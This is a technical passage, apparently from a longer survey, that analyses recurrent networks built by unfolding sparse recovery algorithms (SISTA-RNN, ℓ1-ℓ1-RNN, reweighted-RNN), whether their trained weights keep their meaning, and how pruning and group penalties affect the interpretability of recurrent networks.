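For negative v, the function is the mirror image. Suppose γ₁ = 0.2, γ₂ = 0.1 and v = 0.5. Every u from 0.6 to 0.8 gives exactly 0.5, and every u from −0.3 to 0.1 gives exactly 0. A u of 0.9 gives 0.6, and a u of 0.4 gives 0.3. A unit therefore outputs 0 or keeps its predicted value, v, unless u falls outside these two ranges. The previous state reaches every layer through v, so the shape of each unit's activation function changes from one time step to the next.

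Le and colleagues tested the network on moving MNIST, a set of 10,000 synthetic videos in which handwritten digits drift across a black background. Each video has 20 frames, which they shrank from 64 by 64 to 16 by 16 pixels. The dictionary has 1,024 atoms for 256 pixels, so each layer has 1,024 units. Unlike in the photograph experiment, the measurement matrix was trainable, so each network could learn which measurements to take. In the table below, the measurement rate is the number of measurements divided by the number of pixels, and the other entries are PSNR in dB.

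| Measurement rate | Plain stacked RNN | LSTM | GRU | SISTA-RNN | ℓ1-ℓ1-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38.56 | 37.02 | 40.30 | 42.52 | 44.65 |
| 33% | 35.82 | 34.06 | 37.31 | 37.20 | 38.90 |
| 25% | 33.12 | 31.55 | 33.98 | 33.85 | 34.22 |
| 20% | 30.78 | 29.60 | 31.09 | 30.91 | 30.76 |

With half as many measurements as pixels, the ℓ1-ℓ1-RNN beats the plain RNN by 6.1 dB, which means its squared error is about a quarter as large. The lead falls to 3.1 dB at a measurement rate of 33 percent and 1.1 dB at 25 percent, and disappears at 20 percent, where the GRU does best. The SISTA-RNN's lead over the plain RNN shrinks in the same way. This is odd if the sparsity assumption explains the lead, because a good assumption about the signal should help most when there are few measurements. Possibly the unfolded layers gain mainly from repeatedly comparing their estimate with the input, which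 helps more when the input nearly determines the frame.

The sparse explanation is also doubtful because the ℓ1-ℓ1-RNN has more active units than a frame has pixels. After training, 55 percent of the entries in its last layer were zero, which leaves roughly 460 nonzero entries for 256 pixels. Sparse recovery ordinarily relies on codes with fewer nonzero entries than measurements. Le and colleagues left the effect of sparsity on reconstruction quality to future work.

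The unfolded networks are much smaller. Going by the matrix dimensions, a three-layer GRU of this width has about 16 million parameters, and the SISTA-RNN has about 0.34 million. At the three lower rates, their results are within 0.2 dB of each other. The comparison with the LSTM is less informative because Le and colleagues could not get a three-layer LSTM to train and used two layers.

### Adding free matrices and thresholds

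The next design from the same group relaxes the model considerably. Luong and colleagues reweight both ℓ1 terms:

½‖x_t − ADh_t‖² + λ₁‖g ∘ Zh_t‖₁ + λ₂‖g ∘ (Zh_t − Gh_{t−1})‖₁

Z is a square matrix that mixes the entries of the code, g is a vector of positive weights, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In the unfolded network, the reweighted-RNN, each layer l has its own trained Z_l and g_l. The layer takes the usual gradient step, multiplies the result by Z_l, and applies the ℓ1-ℓ1 activation function with both thresholds of unit i multiplied by the i-th entry of g_l. Doubling that entry doubles the width of both flat parts of the function, so the unit is more likely to stay at zero or at its predicted value. If every Z_l is the identity matrix and every weight is 1, the network is the ℓ1-ℓ1-RNN.

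Luong and colleagues compared these networks on the same 16-by-16 videos. In one of their baselines, the independently recurrent network (IndRNN), each unit receives only its own previous value through the recurrence, but the connections between layers are dense. The results below are for a measurement rate of 20 percent. The parameter counts follow from the matrix dimensions, assuming three layers of 1,024 units and 51 measurements.

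| Network | PSNR (dB) | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RNN | 31.14 | 5.6 |
| SISTA-RNN | 31.53 | 0.34 |
| ℓ1-ℓ1-RNN | 30.79 | 1.3 |
| IndRNN | 32.90 | 2.4 |
| Reweighted-RNN | 34.19 | 4.5 |

The plain RNN and the SISTA-RNN scored 0.4 and 0.6 dB higher here than in the 2019 experiment at the same rate. Differences of a few tenths of a decibel between networks therefore mean little, so the SISTA-RNN, the ℓ1-ℓ1-RNN and the plain RNN are about equally accurate at this rate. The reweighted-RNN's 3 dB lead over the plain RNN is too large to dismiss, since it corresponds to about half the squared error.

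That lead probably comes from adding free parameters to a network that compares its estimate with the input at every layer and can hold each unit at its predicted value. The ℓ1-ℓ1-RNN already assumes sparse codes and sparse changes, but it did slightly worse than the plain RNN. The gain of 3.4 dB appeared only with the free matrices and separate thresholds, which more than triple the number of parameters. The number of parameters alone doesn't explain the gain, because the plain RNN has even more.

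Shlezinger and colleagues describe theoretical work on non-recurrent networks for sparse recovery, in which unfolded designs could fit more training examples than ordinary feedforward networks with the same number of parameters. However, a trained network can have this greater capacity without following the sparse model.

The IndRNN is not derived from sparse recovery, but it beat both the SISTA-RNN and the ℓ1-ℓ1-RNN by more than 1 dB. The recurrence matrix in each of its layers has only 1,024 nonzero entries out of more than a million. On this task, restricting the recurrent connections helped more than deriving the network from an algorithm that computes sparse codes.

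To test whether the sparse model is the reason these networks work, we would compare a generic RNN that receives the input at every layer against the SISTA-RNN, and a reweighted-RNN with an ordinary ReLU activation against the full reweighted-RNN. If either altered network matched its counterpart, the sparse model would be a useful source of architectures but not the reason they work. The extra freedom also has a drawback, because the free matrices improve accuracy by loosening the link between the weights and a stated model.

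### A guarantee for new sequences

Luong and colleagues also proved a generalisation bound for the reweighted-RNN, which is a limit on how much worse the network can do on new data than on its training data. The bound holds with high probability for any weights within stated limits. It shrinks with the square root of the number of training sequences, so four times as many sequences halve it. It grows with the length of the sequences, at a rate that depends on the size of the weights.

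In each layer, one unit has the largest sum of absolute incoming weights from the state. The product of these largest sums across layers limits how much a difference in the state can grow in one time step. If the product is below 1, old differences fade and the bound grows roughly with the square root of the sequence length, but if it is above 1, the bound grows exponentially. Over the 20 frames of a moving-MNIST video, the accumulated factor is at most 8.8 for a product of 0.9, but about a million for a product of 2.

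This condition is hard to meet, because a row of 1,024 weights has an absolute sum below 1 only if the weights have an average magnitude below about 0.001. Le and colleagues drew initial weights uniformly between −1/32 and 1/32, which makes the sum for a full row about 16. An ordinary layer of that width would therefore start far above the limit, and meeting the condition requires some way to keep the weights small.

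*Generalization error bounds for deep unfolding RNNs* (Joukovsky, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), a later peer-reviewed version, compares the bounds with actual errors on standard sequence classification tasks. The researchers report that their bounds depend less steeply on the number of time steps than similar bounds for other recent recurrent networks. The reweighted-RNN reached tight bounds with little loss of accuracy, but only when they trained it with explicit regularisation, an added penalty that limits the weights. They also found that unfolded networks can outperform traditional RNNs at classification, which is useful evidence because the task is to predict a label rather than reconstruct a signal.

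It is again hard to tell how much of this is due to sparsity, because limiting the weights also tightens bounds for ordinary networks. But Shlezinger and colleagues describe a result for non-recurrent unfolded networks in which soft-thresholding itself lowers the complexity measure behind such bounds, making them smaller than those for comparable ReLU networks. They caution that these bounds cover every network in a class, so the trained network may do much better than its bound guarantees. A loose bound for the plain RNN is therefore not evidence that it generalises badly.

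### Harder data

The reconstruction tasks suit the sparse assumption unusually well. Photographs have few large wavelet coefficients, and a moving-MNIST frame is mostly black. The measurements also come from exactly the linear formula that the algorithm assumes, and in the photograph experiment they contain no noise. Processing a photograph column by column is artificial, since all the columns are available at once.

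The baselines are also old. The LSTM dates from 1997, the GRU from 2014 and the IndRNN from 2018. None of these comparisons includes attention or the linear recurrent layers of current language models, so we cannot judge from them how an unfolded network would compare with either.

*Designing Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks for Video Reconstruction Via Deep Unfolding* (2021), the journal version of the reweighted-RNN work, applies the networks to small patches of video frames from several datasets and reports that they outperform various RNNs. The task is still reconstruction from linear measurements.

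More recent work on video still uses unfolding but often drops the recurrence. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) describes one example, the Deep Unfolded Sequential Transformer (DUST), which De Weerdt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its objective keeps the sparse code, the dictionary and the measurement matrix for each frame, but replaces the prediction from the previous frame with a term that relates the codes of all frames to one another. Unfolding that term produces an attention layer, and each stage of the network applies attention and then a LISTA layer. The codes still have a meaning in an explicit model, but the network no longer condenses the past into a hidden state.

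Another application is video snapshot compressive imaging, in which a camera merges several frames into one exposure and software separates them. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Differential Unfolding* that unfolded networks are now the predominant approach to this problem. They criticize existing designs for repeating the same heavy computation at every stage, although the estimate hardly changes in the later stages. Their network alternates heavy stages with light ones. With nine stages, they report the best reconstruction quality to date, using about half the parameters and a quarter of the arithmetic of DADUN, an earlier unfolded network.

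This is good evidence that unfolding can compete on difficult data. It is much weaker evidence for sparse codes, because the most computationally demanding part of each stage in these networks is a complex learned prior, a component that supplies the assumptions about what video looks like. In the SISTA-RNN, a single ℓ1 penalty and a linear prediction supplied the assumptions about the data.

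## Do the weights keep their meaning after training?

Before training, the weights of a SISTA-RNN come from a stated objective. Training then adjusts them to make the reconstructed images more accurate, and the new values may no longer make sense in that objective. Wisdom and colleagues called the weights "perfectly interpretable" in 2016, but they also published the learned values of three shared parameters, which we can use to check the claim. The last two rows of the table follow from the first three.

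| Quantity | Role | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ₁ | penalty on the size of the code | 0.5 | 3.07 |
| λ₂ | penalty on departing from the prediction | 1 | −0.04 |
| α | inverse step size | 1 | 2.02 |
| λ₁/α | threshold of each unit | 0.5 | 1.52 |
| λ₂/α | pull towards the prediction in higher layers | 1 | −0.02 |

Wisdom and colleagues interpret the rise in λ₁ as a greater emphasis on sparsity and the rise in α as a smaller step. Both readings are reasonable, and the threshold did triple. But λ₁ should be proportional to the variance of the measurement noise, and the experiment has no noise, so taken literally λ₁ should be zero. The learned value is a useful measure of how strongly the network trims its codes, but it doesn't estimate any property of the sensor or the photographs.

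### A penalty below zero

The negative λ₂ is a more serious problem. In the statistical model, λ₂ is a noise variance times a precision, which is the inverse of a variance. A variance is an average of squares, so neither factor can be negative, and no noise level or prediction error could produce a λ₂ of −0.04.

The objective also no longer has a minimum, so there is no best code for the network to approximate. With 32 measurements of 128 pixels, the signal can change in at least 96 independent directions without affecting the measurements. Along these directions, the squared error stays constant and the ℓ1 penalty grows in proportion to the distance, but the λ₂ term now falls with the square of the distance. The λ₂ term eventually outweighs the ℓ1 penalty, and the objective decreases without limit.

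Each higher layer widens the gap between its current estimate and the predicted code by about 2 percent, where the original algorithm would have narrowed it. With only three layers, this has little effect. The first layer still starts from the predicted code, because λ₂ cancels out of its recurrence matrix. The trained network therefore uses the previous column almost entirely as a starting point for the solver. In the original model, the starting point has no statistical meaning, since SISTA would reach the same answer from any start if it ran long enough. So after training, the network's memory works mainly through a part of the algorithm that the statistical model doesn't describe.

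Wisdom and colleagues acknowledge that λ₂ has lost its interpretation and suggest constraining it to be nonnegative. They present this as an example of using a trained model to improve its design. This counts in favour of their approach, because an LSTM has no parameter whose sign could reveal such a problem.

The constraint would make the objective valid again, with a minimum that the layers could approach, but it probably wouldn't restore the prediction's intended role. If the reconstruction error is lowest at a slightly negative λ₂, constrained training will tend to leave λ₂ at or near zero, where the penalty on departing from the prediction disappears. The constraint also wouldn't make λ₂ an estimate of noise times precision, because training would still set λ₂ according to its effect on the images.

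### Matrices that barely moved

The dictionary D and the prediction matrix F looked the same after training as before. Wisdom and colleagues take this as a sign that wavelets and the identity matrix suit the data. But training may have left the matrices nearly unchanged for other reasons. For example, small changes to either matrix may hardly affect the error, and a better dictionary may lie far from the starting point.

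The first reading doesn't easily explain the results. Untrained SISTA uses the same D and F but is far less accurate. If these matrices barely changed, the improvement came from the three numbers in the table, the initial state, the network's copy of the measurement matrix A, or changes to D and F too small to notice in a picture of 16,384 entries. We know the correct value of A, and the sensor doesn't change during training, so any change to the network's copy makes it a less accurate description of the sensor, even if the images improve.

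The starting point also affects where training ends. Wisdom and colleagues found this in 2017 with a randomly initialised SISTA-RNN, although its layers had separate parameters. A better test would start the shared-parameter network from a different dictionary, such as cosine waves, or from wavelets with added noise. If training recovered the wavelets, the case for a good match would be much stronger.

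### Training on the signal or on the objective

Supervised training can stop a network from minimising its original objective, even when the dictionary and the penalty are fixed. In *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery*, Nagahisa, Hayakawa and Iiguni (2025) unfolded ISTA into 120 layers and trained only the step sizes. The network had to recover signals with 300 entries, about 30 of them nonzero, from 210 noisy measurements. When trained on the true signals, it recovered them more accurately than ISTA but did not minimise ISTA's objective. The network reached nearly the same solution as ISTA, in fewer iterations, when it was trained on the objective instead.

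Minimising the ℓ1 objective conflicts with recovering the true signal because ℓ1 shrinkage biases the code that minimises the objective, and supervised training teaches the network to correct that bias. Each layer in this network is still an exact ISTA step, but the layers together no longer minimise that objective. Wisdom and colleagues also trained on the true signal, and they let many more parameters change.

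Training on the objective protects the meaning of the weights much better. In *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding*, Ablin, Moreau and colleagues (2019) consider LISTA networks whose parameters converge as the network gets deeper and whose output approaches the minimiser of the objective for every input in a certain range. They prove that the learned matrix in the deep layers of such a network must align with the original dictionary, and only a step size remains free.

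The proof uses inputs close to a single atom. The best code for such an input uses only that atom, and it stays the same if the input changes slightly at right angles to the atom. A correct layer must therefore return the same code for all of these inputs, which is possible only if the corresponding column of the learned matrix points in the same direction as the atom. Repeating the argument for each atom determines the whole matrix. Ablin and colleagues also trained a 40-layer network on a small problem, and its deep layers did approach the dictionary in this way.

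They then built a network that learns only one step size per layer, so its dictionary keeps its meaning by construction. It performed best when the penalty was strong and the codes very sparse. With a weak penalty, a network with free matrices did better. Keeping the dictionary fixed therefore hurts performance only a little on some problems and more on others.

The theorem doesn't cover the SISTA-RNN, which has three layers and learns from true images. Training it on its own objective wouldn't be a simple remedy. Lowering λ₁ always lowers the objective, so training would push the penalty to zero unless someone fixed λ₁ beforehand. Even with the initial parameters fixed, the network would at best learn to match SISTA run to convergence, losing most of the accuracy that supervised training added.

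### Separate layers and free matrices

The layers of the 2016 network share their parameters. After training, A, D, F and λ₁ still have the same roles in the original objective, although A may no longer match the sensor. λ₂ keeps its role only if it isn't negative, and α was never part of the objective.

In the 2017 network, training changes each layer's W, V and S directly. Wisdom and colleagues treat the result as SISTA with different parameters in each layer, but this generally fails for S, the matrix that carries the state up from the layer below. In SISTA's formula, S is always symmetric, because any two atoms, such as 17 and 40, influence each other equally through their overlap. A symmetric 128 by 128 matrix has 8,256 free entries, but training can change all 16,384. Ordinary gradient training updates the two directions differently, so S will generally become asymmetric, and then no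 choice of A, D, λ₂ and α for that layer can reproduce it. Measuring the asymmetry of the trained S would show how far the network has moved from any objective of SISTA's kind.

The layers in the reweighted-RNN of Luong and colleagues share A, D, G and both penalties, and differ only in the mixing matrix Z and the weights g. A is more likely to keep its meaning here than in the photograph experiment, because training also chooses the measurements, so A describes the sensor whatever value it takes. The penalties are less informative because they affect the network only through their products with g, so doubling both penalties and halving every entry of g leaves the network unchanged.

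Because of Z, the layers are not, in general, steps towards the minimum of a stated objective. Suppose the signal is a single number, with A = D = 1, Z = 2 in every layer, a step size of ½ and no penalties. If the observation is 1, a signal of 1 matches it exactly. Starting from zero, the three layers produce 1, 2 and 3. The first estimate is correct, but the next two move away from it because each layer multiplies the previous estimate by Z even when there is no error left to correct. Training would presumably avoid such a bad Z.

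Luong and colleagues argue that each layer's two matrices satisfy the relation that LISTA needs to converge. However, that relation has the identity matrix where their formula has Z, so it holds only if Z approaches the identity in the deep layers. Those layers would then go back to having no free matrices.

### When there is only one sparse code

Even a network that solves its objective perfectly may return the wrong code, because several sparse codes can fit the same measurements. Whether this can happen depends on how similar the columns of AD are. The usual measure is the coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different columns after scaling each to length 1. It is 0 if all columns are at right angles and 1 if two of them point along the same line. If the true code has k nonzero entries and

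k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

then, without noise, no other code with k or fewer nonzero entries produces the same measurements. Minimising the ℓ1 sum among the codes that fit also finds the true one.

The code is unique because two different codes with k nonzero entries cannot give the same measurements. If they did, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries, and AD would map it to zero. At most 2k − 1 other columns of AD would then have to cancel the column with the largest coefficient in this difference. Each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it, so cancellation requires (2k − 1)μ to be at least 1, which the condition on k rules out.

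For the earlier pair of atoms with an inner product of 0.9, the condition gives k < 1.06, so it covers codes that use one atom. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, the Welch bound sets a minimum on μ:

μ ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

With m = 32 and n = 128, as in the photograph experiment, μ is at least about 0.154, so k must be below 3.75 and the guarantee covers at most three active coefficients. Wisdom and colleagues do not report this limit, which is calculated here from the dimensions alone and assumes the best possible matrix. A random matrix of this size typically has a μ of around 0.6, which lowers the limit to one. Photographs need more than three active coefficients, because the wavelet code of a column includes eight for the average brightness of its different parts, and in most photographs nearly all eight are nonzero.

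Guarantees for random matrices allow codes with more nonzero entries. If the entries of a 32 by 128 matrix come from a continuous distribution, any 32 columns are almost certainly linearly independent, so no two codes with at most 16 nonzero entries each produce the same measurements. Finding the right code may still require searching through many combinations of columns. For large random matrices, efficient algorithms can recover codes whose number of nonzero entries grows almost in proportion to the number of measurements, while the coherence condition only allows it to grow with the square root of the number of measurements.

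Many of these stronger results rely on the restricted isometry property, which requires every small set of columns to be nearly at right angles. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Maximal Sparsity with Deep Networks?* that we usually can't check this for a given matrix. For example, one such guarantee for codes with three nonzero entries requires the property to hold for every set of nine columns, and a matrix with 128 columns has about 19 trillion such sets.

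### Dictionaries that reconstruct equally well

If training also learns the dictionary, even a perfect reconstruction doesn't determine the order, sign or length of the atoms. The signal stays the same if we reorder the atoms and reorder the code to match, flip the sign of an atom and its coefficient, or double the length of an atom and halve its coefficient.

Changes of order and sign are harmless as long as people remember that unit 17 in one training run need not correspond to unit 17 in another. Sparse autoencoders can differ more deeply between runs, by learning different components. Changes of scale cause more trouble because the ℓ1 penalty depends on scale. In ISTA, if we double every atom, halve the starting code, double λ₁ and multiply α by four, the output signal stays the same. A larger λ₁ therefore indicates a stronger preference for sparsity only if the atoms have kept their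 lengths. D barely changed in the 2016 experiment, so we can compare λ₁ before and after training there. In other experiments, researchers usually have to fix the atoms' lengths before making that comparison.

A dictionary with more atoms than the signal has entries creates a further ambiguity. Take the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. The signal (1, 1) is the sum of the first two, and also √2 times the third. Sparse recovery selects the second description because it uses one atom and has the smaller ℓ1 sum. If the signal came from two separate causes that happened to coincide, sparse recovery reconstructs it perfectly but from the wrong component.

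The moving-digit experiments have this problem on a larger scale, with 1,024 atoms for 256 pixels. Even if a network reproduces every pixel, infinitely many codes would give the same frame. The photograph experiment is safer because its dictionary has 128 orthogonal atoms for 128 pixels, so each column has exactly one code, and errors in the image and the code are the same size. But the 2016 network's typical error was about 24 grey levels out of 255, large enough that some coefficients that should be zero might not be, or the reverse. A low reconstruction error in either experiment therefore does not show that the network found the right components.

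### Testing for the right nonzero entries

A more direct test compares the support of the recovered code, meaning the positions of its nonzero entries, with the true support. Xin and colleagues trained networks that process one fixed input to predict, for each atom, whether the true code uses it. They argue that the positions are often more important than the values, and that standard algorithms can get the positions badly wrong when the columns of the dictionary are strongly correlated. They report that trained networks can find the sparsest code in cases where existing methods fail.

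Their analysis complicates the case for sharing learned weights across layers. A network with shared weights can compensate for some correlation between atoms, for instance by filtering out a pattern common to all the atoms. But they show that if the dictionary contains clusters of very similar atoms, reliable recovery can require different weights in different layers, so that the network can first find the right cluster and then the right atom within it. Separate weights are harder to interpret as the parameters of one objective, but here they help the network find the right components. Someone who wants to know which atoms produced a signal might sensibly accept this trade-off.

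*From Bayesian Sparsity to Gated Recurrent Nets* (2017) addresses correlated dictionaries by unfolding a different algorithm, sparse Bayesian learning, whose iterations become variants of LSTM cells. This suggests that gates can also have a meaning in an explicit model, at least in a network built for sparse recovery.

Other proofs concern the support, which is the set of nonzero entries in the code. *Ada-LISTA* (2020) proves, under its assumptions, that every nonzero entry in the network's estimate is also nonzero in the true code, though the network may miss some of the true entries. It also bounds the remaining error. *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* adds a step called support selection, in which each layer treats a certain share of the entries as trusted and handles them differently. This speeds up convergence to the true code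 in both theory and experiments.

Such proofs usually establish that good weights exist, but training might find different ones. The survey *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022) explains that the basic convergence result for LISTA holds for some sequence of parameters. Shlezinger and colleagues note that guarantees about training unfolded networks remain relatively scarce. *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Deep Unfolding Network for Block-Sparse Signal Recovery* (2021) also warns that all LISTA-type networks become less accurate as the number of active entries grows.

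These studies concern networks with no memory of earlier inputs. The main experiments on the SISTA-RNN and the reweighted-RNN evaluate the reconstructed images but do not compare the recovered support with the true support. This comparison would have been easy for the photographs, because multiplying a column by Dᵀ gives its wavelet code. Wisdom and colleagues obtained the oracle starts for their baselines this way. A cleaner experiment would generate sequences from the SISTA model with known sparse codes and count how many of the trained network's nonzero entries are in the right places. It could also compare the learned λ₁, λ₂ and F with the values that produced the data.

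## What happens when connections are removed from an ordinary recurrent network?

Deriving a recurrent network from a sparse recovery algorithm gives its weights a meaning but leaves most of them nonzero. Another approach is to start with an ordinary recurrent network, whose weights have no assigned meaning, and remove most of them. Engineers mostly do this to save memory and computing time. Whether it also makes the network easier to explain depends on which weights remain. It also depends on which units those weights connect over several steps, because the network reuses the same weights at every step.

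### Three ways to remove weights

Pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. In *Exploring Sparsity in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Narang, Elsen and colleagues (2017) do this gradually during training. Each weight has a mask, which starts at 1. Every 100 updates, the algorithm sets the mask to 0 for weights whose absolute values are below a threshold, and after every update it multiplies each weight by its mask. The threshold starts rising after the first pass through the training data, rises faster after a quarter of training and stops rising halfway through, so the remaining weights have the second half of training to adapt. To choose the final threshold, they take the 90th percentile of the absolute weights in a network they trained earlier.

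An ℓ1 penalty of strength λ on individual weights works like the penalty on codes in ISTA. Training can alternate between a gradient step and soft-thresholding, which sets small weights to zero and, unlike pruning, also shrinks the remaining weights.

A group penalty treats all the weights from one input as a unit. Column j of the input matrix V holds the weights from input j to every hidden unit, and the penalty is

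λ(‖V_{:1}‖₂ + ‖V_{:2}‖₂ + …)

where ‖V_{:j}‖₂ is the length of column j, the square root of its sum of squares. The corresponding shrinking step with threshold τ multiplies a column of length ℓ by 1 − τ/ℓ, or sets the whole column to zero if ℓ is below τ.

The table shows the result of applying one round of each method to a network with three inputs and three hidden units. Each row lists the weights from one input to the three units. The thresholds are 0.3 for pruning and the ℓ1 penalty, and 0.45 for the group penalty. They are far larger than in real training so that one round shows the effect.

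| | Original | Pruning | ℓ1 penalty | Group penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.8, 0, 0.4 | 0.5, 0, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.05, 0.2 |
| Input 2 | 0.1, 0.8, −0.4 | 0, 0.8, −0.4 | 0, 0.5, −0.1 | 0.05, 0.4, −0.2 |
| Input 3 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Nonzero weights | 9 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The group penalty leaves the most nonzero weights, but it is the only method that removes input 3. After pruning or the ℓ1 step, input 3 still reaches unit 1, and unit 1 can pass it on to the other units at the next step. So we can't conclude from either of those matrices that the network ignores input 3.

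An input with an empty column has no effect on the network, whichever method emptied the column, but removing weights one at a time rarely empties a column. An LSTM with 10 units has 40 weights per input. If pruning removed 90 percent of the weights at random, an input would have about a 1.5 percent chance of losing all 40.

The choice of group also matters. *Block-Sparse Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) sets weights to zero in blocks rather than individually, but a block of zeros that covers only some of an input's weights does not rule that input out. A penalty on single weights is enough to rule out a dependency if each weight represents a whole dependency. *Estimation of Granger causality through Artificial Neural Networks* applies an ℓ1 penalty to a network with no hidden layer, where each weight links one past value of one series directly to one output.

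### What pruning costs in accuracy

Narang and colleagues tested their method on speech recognition, with 2,100 hours of English speech for training and 3.5 hours for validation. Their main network has seven recurrent layers that process the recording in both directions. They also pruned GRU networks. The error rate in the table is the percentage of characters the network gets wrong.

| Network | Units per layer | Parameters (millions) | Error rate (%) |
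|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, dense | 704 | 11.6 | 14.50 |
| Plain, dense | 1,760 | 67 | 10.67 |
| Plain, pruned | 1,760 | 8.3 | 12.88 |
| Plain, dense | 2,560 | 141 | 9.43 |
| Plain, pruned | 2,560 | 11.1 | 10.59 |
| Plain, pruned | 3,072 | 16.7 | 10.25 |
| GRU, dense | 2,560 | 115 | 9.55 |
| GRU, pruned | 2,560 | 13 | 10.87 |
| GRU, pruned | 3,568 | 17.8 | 9.76 |

Removing roughly 90 percent of the weights raised the error rate by 12 to 21 percent relative to the same network without pruning. But a large pruned network did much better than a small dense one when each had about 11 million parameters. The pruned network, with 2,560 units per layer, had an error rate of 10.59 percent, and the dense one, with 704 units per layer, had 14.50 percent. The pruned network also did slightly better than a dense network with six times as many parameters.

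Gradual pruning also worked better than removing all the small weights at once. When Narang and colleagues removed them all at once, the error rate was between 13.3 and 13.8 percent if they did so by the twelfth of 20 passes through the data, and 26.3 percent if they waited until the fifteenth. The network apparently needs time to adjust to the missing weights.

These experiments measured size, speed and accuracy, but did not test whether anyone could explain the pruned networks. The method that works best for compression may even be unhelpful for explanation, because it starts with more units than a dense network would need. The most accurate of the pruned plain networks has 3,072 units per layer to explain, instead of 1,760. Removing 95 percent of the weights from a layer of 1,760 units also made it only 2.8 times as fast, although the reduced memory traffic would suggest a roughly twentyfold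 gain.

All of Narang and colleagues' networks are close to 90 percent sparse, so their results don't show where accuracy begins to fall. Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, measured how performance declined as they removed 10 to 80 percent of the recurrent weights. They trained fully connected networks on eight neuroscience tasks that involve working memory, judging intervals and producing sequences, then pruned them without retraining. Removing weights at random brought performance close to chance even when they removed few. Removing the smallest weights preserved performance much better. It was still well above chance with 60 percent of the weights removed, but fell to about chance at 80 percent.

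The method they were testing, noise-prune, did better. It feeds noise into the network and measures how the activity of each pair of units varies together. If two units joined by a positive weight fluctuate in step, the connection between them is probably redundant, because they already share information through other routes. For a positive weight w from unit j to unit i, the probability of keeping the connection is

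p = K w Var(x_i − x_j)

where x_i and x_j are the activities of the two units and K sets the overall sparsity. The method then draws at random which connections to keep and divides each surviving weight by its p. A weight of 0.5 with p = 0.25 therefore becomes either 2 or 0, and its average stays at 0.5.

Averaged over the whole range of sparsity, noise-prune kept 86 percent of the original performance, compared with 69 percent for removing the smallest weights. At 80 percent sparsity, it was the only method that kept a significant share. Much of the gain came from the random draw and the rescaling, since the result was almost as good when Senthil and Chaudhuri applied those two steps with probabilities based only on the size of each weight. Limiting the rescaling factor to 3.7 improved noise-prune further, because very small values of p otherwise produce very large weights that can make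 the network unstable.

Together, the two studies suggest that a recurrent network can lose around 90 percent of its weights with a moderate drop in performance if it is pruned during training, and considerably fewer otherwise. The tasks and networks differ too much for a more precise comparison. Senthil and Chaudhuri expect that repeated pruning and retraining would improve their results as well.

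The study measures performance, not how easily a network can be explained, but it gives a reason to be careful with pruned wiring diagrams. Noise-prune can replace a set of redundant connections with a few strengthened ones, and a second random draw from the same trained network would probably keep different ones. If both pruned networks perform the task, neither diagram shows the one set of connections that the original network relied on. The surviving weights are also hard to interpret. For a positive weight w with p below 1, the new weight is w/p = 1/(K Var(x_i − x_j)), which no longer contains w, so the connection's original strength can't be recovered from it.

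### Few inputs per step, many over time

Sparse weights limit each unit in a single layer to a few inputs, but in a recurrent network the number of earlier units that a unit depends on can grow with each step back in time. Suppose a network has 100 units and each one receives three recurrent connections, so 97 percent of the recurrent weights are zero. Each unit's new value depends on at most 3 units from one step earlier. Each of those depends on at most 3 units from the step before, so the original unit can depend on up to 9 units from two steps earlier, 27 from three and 81 from four. Five steps back, the limit of 243 exceeds the size of the network, so the unit may depend on all 100 units.

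If we choose the connections at random, some routes overlap, so routes of two, three, four and five steps link a unit to about 9, 23, 50 and 78 units on average. In the speech networks, two steps can be enough to cover the whole layer, because a layer of 1,760 units that has lost 90 percent of its recurrent weights still has about 176 connections into each unit.

The number of zeros doesn't determine how far the dependence spreads. We could instead divide the 100 units into 25 groups of four and let each unit receive connections only from the other three in its group. This network also has 300 recurrent weights, but no unit depends on more than four units, however long the sequence is. Ordinary pruning doesn't favour this arrangement. *Investigating Sparsity in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) prunes the input weights and the recurrent weights separately as well as together, which is useful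 here because only the recurrent weights spread influence between units.

A unit can depend on many others without depending strongly on any of them. If every weight in the 100-unit network is 0.3, each of the 243 routes into a unit over five steps passes on only about 0.24 percent of the value at its start. But the effects add up. If all the units are active and each had been higher by 1 five steps earlier, the unit would now be higher by 0.59. An explanation that ignored every route because each one is weak would miss this increase.

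Removing connections makes the routes far easier to trace. In the dense 100-unit network described earlier, 10^18 routes connect one unit to another over ten steps. With three connections per unit, an average pair of units has about 590. A computer can list them all, though a person would still need a way to summarise them.

### Ruling out an input altogether

One way to avoid this problem is to restrict what enters the network and leave the recurrent connections unrestricted. *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series* (Tank, Shojaie and colleagues, 2018) uses the group penalty this way to find which series in a set help to predict which others. Series j is Granger non-causal for series i if changing the past of j, with the past of every other series held fixed, never changes the prediction of i. This definition concerns prediction, so one series may help to predict another without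 influencing it if an unrecorded factor affects both.

Tank and colleagues train a separate LSTM for each series they want to predict, so an input series can be removed from one prediction and kept in another. In a shared network, setting the column of input weights for series j to zero would remove j from every prediction. Each LSTM has four input matrices, and the penalty treats an input's weights in all four as one group. If the whole group is zero, the series never enters that LSTM, so it can't affect the prediction at any delay.

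The recurrent weights are not penalized, so training can leave them dense. The method therefore identifies which series a prediction uses but not how the LSTM combines them. An input with nonzero weights might also have no effect. For example, two hidden units could respond to it identically while the output subtracts one from the other. Tank and colleagues acknowledge that empty columns are sufficient but not necessary for non-causality, and rely on the penalty to make such cancellations unlikely.

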